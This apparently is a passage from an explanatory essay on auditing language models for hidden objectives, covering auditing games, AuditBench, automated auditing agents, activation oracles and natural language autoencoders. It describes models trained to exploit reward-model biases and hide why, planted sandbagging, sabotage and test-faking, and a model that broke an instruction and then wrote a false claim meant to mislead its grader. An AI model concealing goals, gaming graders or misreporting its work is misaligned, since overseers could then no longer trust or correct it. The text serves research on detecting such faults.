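Testing whether the diagnosis helped also requires comparing the repair with one that ignores the diagnosis. Kulesza and colleagues gave some participants no explanations. They found that explanations saved effort, but that plain labelling could produce a better classifier. For SHIFT, a useful comparison would be to switch off 55 of the 67 features at random and then retrain. Hase and colleagues edited the same layer every time, regardless of where tracing had found the fact, and this worked better than following the diagnosis.

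## Can interpretability tools expose hidden faults in language models?

People who tested image classifiers could usually see when a dog had the wrong label. Large language models are harder to investigate. Llama 3.3, an open model that researchers often use for practice audits, has 70 billion weights, over a hundred million times as many as the pneumonia network. A fault in a model like this may appear only in certain conversations, and the model may have been trained to deny it when asked. There is also far too much evidence for a person to read, so another AI system now often does the investigating.

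A fair test needs a model with a hidden fault and investigators who don't know what the fault is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such tests in 2025 and called them auditing games.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model, which scores the language model's answers during training in place of human judges. If the reward model gives flattery high scores, the language model learns to flatter.

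According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers who trained the model invented an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers first taught the model about the study using a large set of made-up documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why it was doing so.

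The researchers left the other five biases out of training to check whether the model had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models or only 47 separate habits. Only a model with the general objective would be expected to show the other five. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 with a simpler training method, and their model began to act on the five untrained biases. The planted fault is therefore a single objective that produces dozens of odd habits, and an investigator who only lists the habits has not found it.

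Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that succeeded in this auditing game helped the auditor trace the strange behaviour to the training data that caused it. This approach is legitimate, since a company auditing its own model has the data. But in a real case, the documents that caused the behaviour might be extremely rare, or no particular documents might be responsible.

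Marks and colleagues also found clues in the model's writing. It had learned to hide its objective when replying as the assistant, but when they made it write the user's next message instead, 1.2 percent of these messages revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 percent of the continuations did. At that rate, 20 continuations have about a 91 percent chance of including at least one clue, and collecting them requires no access to the network's internals. Neither method worked on the replication after its concealment training, so how much a model reveals seems to depend heavily on how it learned to hide its objective.

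### What a sparse autoencoder shows

For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that SHIFT used to find gender features, rewrites one such list, h, as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, and each d is a fixed pattern of numbers the autoencoder learned in training. Training forces nearly all the strengths a to be zero for any one token, and the few patterns with nonzero strengths are the active features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling these features as the slowest stage and the one where the method becomes less reliable.

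The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues shows what an auditor might learn from an autoencoder. They used a ready-made one that had not been trained on the documents about the Oxford study. Among the features active just before the model's replies, they found one that responded wherever the model acted on a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. The same feature responded to the made-up documents, so the model had apparently linked its habits to the documents' descriptions of reward models.

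This is good evidence of a common cause, but the researchers already knew the answer. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, with some passages about machine learning. An auditor who saw it labelled "technical content" could easily have ignored it, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team win.

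### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start each game without knowing it. Researchers can therefore run the agent repeatedly with different tools and compare the results. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built such an agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that could talk to the model being audited, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

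The agent won Marks and colleagues' game 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have raised its score.

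Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that Bricken's agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the made-up documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as an elaborate way to search those documents.

Bricken and colleagues also built two agents for other parts of an audit. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has named, and 88 percent of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

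### With and without access to internals

One model with one secret is a narrow basis for judging tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained one version of each model not to confess with a weaker method and another with a stronger one, which gave 56 models.

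The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
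| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected in advance by Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" pattern to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Tools that examined the model's internals were most useful on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, where they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four points. The hardest models combined the stronger concealment training with training on demonstrations. On those models, nine of 12 tools did worse than only chatting with the model, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

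Access to a model's internals sometimes helped a lot. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when someone discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, where it used features about regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. But two of the tools that only collect text succeeded in 15 of 16.

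These figures may overstate the value of text tools. The best of them, having the model continue raw text, worked especially well on models trained on documents, probably because it prompted them to produce similar text. A fault that arose from ordinary training might leave no such text to recover. In another 2025 auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

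AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one still gets full credit. A company would need to know how often the agent reports a fault in a model that has none.

### Useful evidence, unsuccessful investigator

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

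Agents often neglected a good tool or used it badly. They never tried the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they could force the first words of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper models in the table helped so much because they produced varied prompts without the agent having to think of them.

A tool could also distract the agent. With the honesty pattern added, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

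Agents didn't always reach the right conclusion, even when they had relevant evidence. On the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing its answers to fit the tests. Another model became wildly enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

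People had similar difficulties with saliency maps. Testers could see a suspicious background highlighted and still not reject the classifier. The agents' difficulties may be easier to fix, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their results still show that a tool's score alone is a poor guide to its value in an audit.

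### Putting activations into words

Labelling features takes time and skill, so researchers have tried training language models to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) lightly retrained a copy of a model to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after a passage. None of the activations used in training came from a model with a planted secret.

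They tested these oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of three such tests.

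An oracle needs someone to ask the right question. Natural language autoencoders, the paired describing and reconstructing models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6, don't. If z is the description of an activation h, and AR(z) is the activation reconstructed from it, the researchers score the reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many tokens. Suppose that always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and reconstructing from the description gives 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The Claude versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

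This formula does not require the description to be readable, so the two models could score well by inventing a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary passages. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

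They then tested these descriptions in a version of Marks and colleagues' game. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original paper. Without access to the training data, it found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs with the descriptions and in under 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The describing model had also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. Some of its descriptions may have drawn on that information as well as on the activation itself. That possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the tool reads what a model is representing at a given moment, though an auditor who only wants to find the motive can still use the clue. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual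 biases but not reward models.

### Faults that nobody planted

Early pre-release versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. The descriptions of one such conversation mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any obvious hint of it in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

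This is probably the strongest evidence for the method so far. Nobody had planted the fault, the tool suggested a cause, and people confirmed it by reading the training data. However, the company already knew about the strange replies, so the tool found the cause of a known fault rather than exposing a hidden one.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to exposing a hidden fault. The model was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about a grader or an intent to mislead. A person who read the code could have caught the false statement, but only the descriptions indicated its purpose.

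The descriptions also give a rough measure of the unspoken awareness of being tested that auditors found in Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports signs of this awareness in 16 percent of conversations in a destructive coding test, where the model never mentioned it, and on 26 percent of problems in a standard programming benchmark. The figure for ordinary use was under 1 percent.

Nobody can look up what a model took a conversation to be, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote the tests more realistically, and it rose when they strengthened a pattern in the network associated with being tested. It failed badly once, on a blackmail test, where the descriptions indicated less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed. This was partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. They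 recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another.

### How the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. According to one description, the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstruction score rose. That score doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true.

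Descriptions get broad themes right more often than details. For example, the description produced from a passage about Korean history might name the right dynasty but invent the source. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which can be checked against it. It is unknown whether the patterns also hold for claims about a model's reasoning, the claims an auditor most wants to rely on.

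Activation oracles have further problems because they respond to questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. A question such as "Is the model hiding a preference for Russia?" also supplies a plausible answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which the oracle infers the surrounding text from the activation and bases its answer on that text, as any reader could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that a concept can be present in the activations even when the oracle can't express it in words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

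A measure of the oracle's confidence would help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five such measures on the secret-word task. If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, the best measure is how far 20 sampled answers agree, after tuning on five secrets that the auditor already knows. However, an auditor looking for an unknown kind of fault may not have any similar known examples to use for tuning.

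*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes making the process easier to inspect by using two models. The first turns the activation back into text, and the second answers questions using only that text. A person can then check whether the text supports the answer. If the text is wrong, though, the fault may lie in the first model rather than the activation.

### Who has to understand the model?

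In an automated audit, an AI agent examines another model's internals, often through descriptions written by a third model, and a person reads the agent's report. The person may understand the full report without being able to read any part of the network. By Michalski's or Rudin's standards, the audit has not made the network more comprehensible.

The answer might be different under Michie's standard, which is based on what people can do after studying a machine's output. A report that the model does whatever it thinks reward models favour could help someone predict its behaviour in new situations, which a list of its habits could not. That would be a gain in comprehension. But the auditing studies grade reports by whether they identify the planted fault, and don't test whether readers get better at predicting the model's behaviour.

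One can argue that a correct diagnosis is enough, and people don't have time to read the evidence anyway. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens, or about six weeks of full-time reading. Another AI system can search or summarise this material quickly, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that any monitor that reads text can use it. In the case of the Russian replies, Anthropic needed to find the bad training examples, but it could correct them without understanding how the network turned them into Russian sentences.

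It is hard to know which diagnoses are correct. An agent that wins 13 percent of its games may write equally good reports in the games it loses. If ten such agents work independently, there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one finds the fault, but someone then has to pick out the right report. The studies of false trust in language models found that people do this poorly when they judge by how convincing an explanation sounds.

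Adding more AI systems to check the reports helps only if they make different mistakes. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the game, the model under investigation, the describing model, the auditor and the grader were all versions of Claude. Two researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the grader until it agreed with them. They also graded 186 descriptions for signs that a model recognised a test, and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent. These checks show that the graders judged the text much as people do, but they can't show that the descriptions were true of the network.

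People therefore need to be able to check the evidence for a diagnosis, which can be far simpler than the model. Michie and Johnston wanted a machine's decisions to be refutable, and an audit report can meet that demand with a prompt that brings out the behaviour, a document from the training data, or an experiment that someone else can repeat. The Russian case had such evidence. The claim that a model privately recognised a test has less, because it rests on a measure that moves in the expected direction. Lindsey writes that investigations of real incidents now often depend on what a model was "thinking", and that Anthropic has to explain the causes to the public. Outsiders would need a prompt, document or experiment they can check themselves to judge those explanations without relying on the company's word.

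A report that finds nothing wrong gives the reader no such evidence to check. Its value depends on how often the auditor finds faults that exist. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. This result is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

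A clean audit report may be only weak evidence that a model has no concealed fault. Suppose one model in ten has a fault like the one in Marks and colleagues' game, and an auditor finds such faults 42 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If the auditor found 95 percent of such faults, the chance would fall to about 0.6 percent. Researchers can estimate these rates only from faults they have planted themselves, which *AuditBench* warns may be easier to find than faults that develop on their own.
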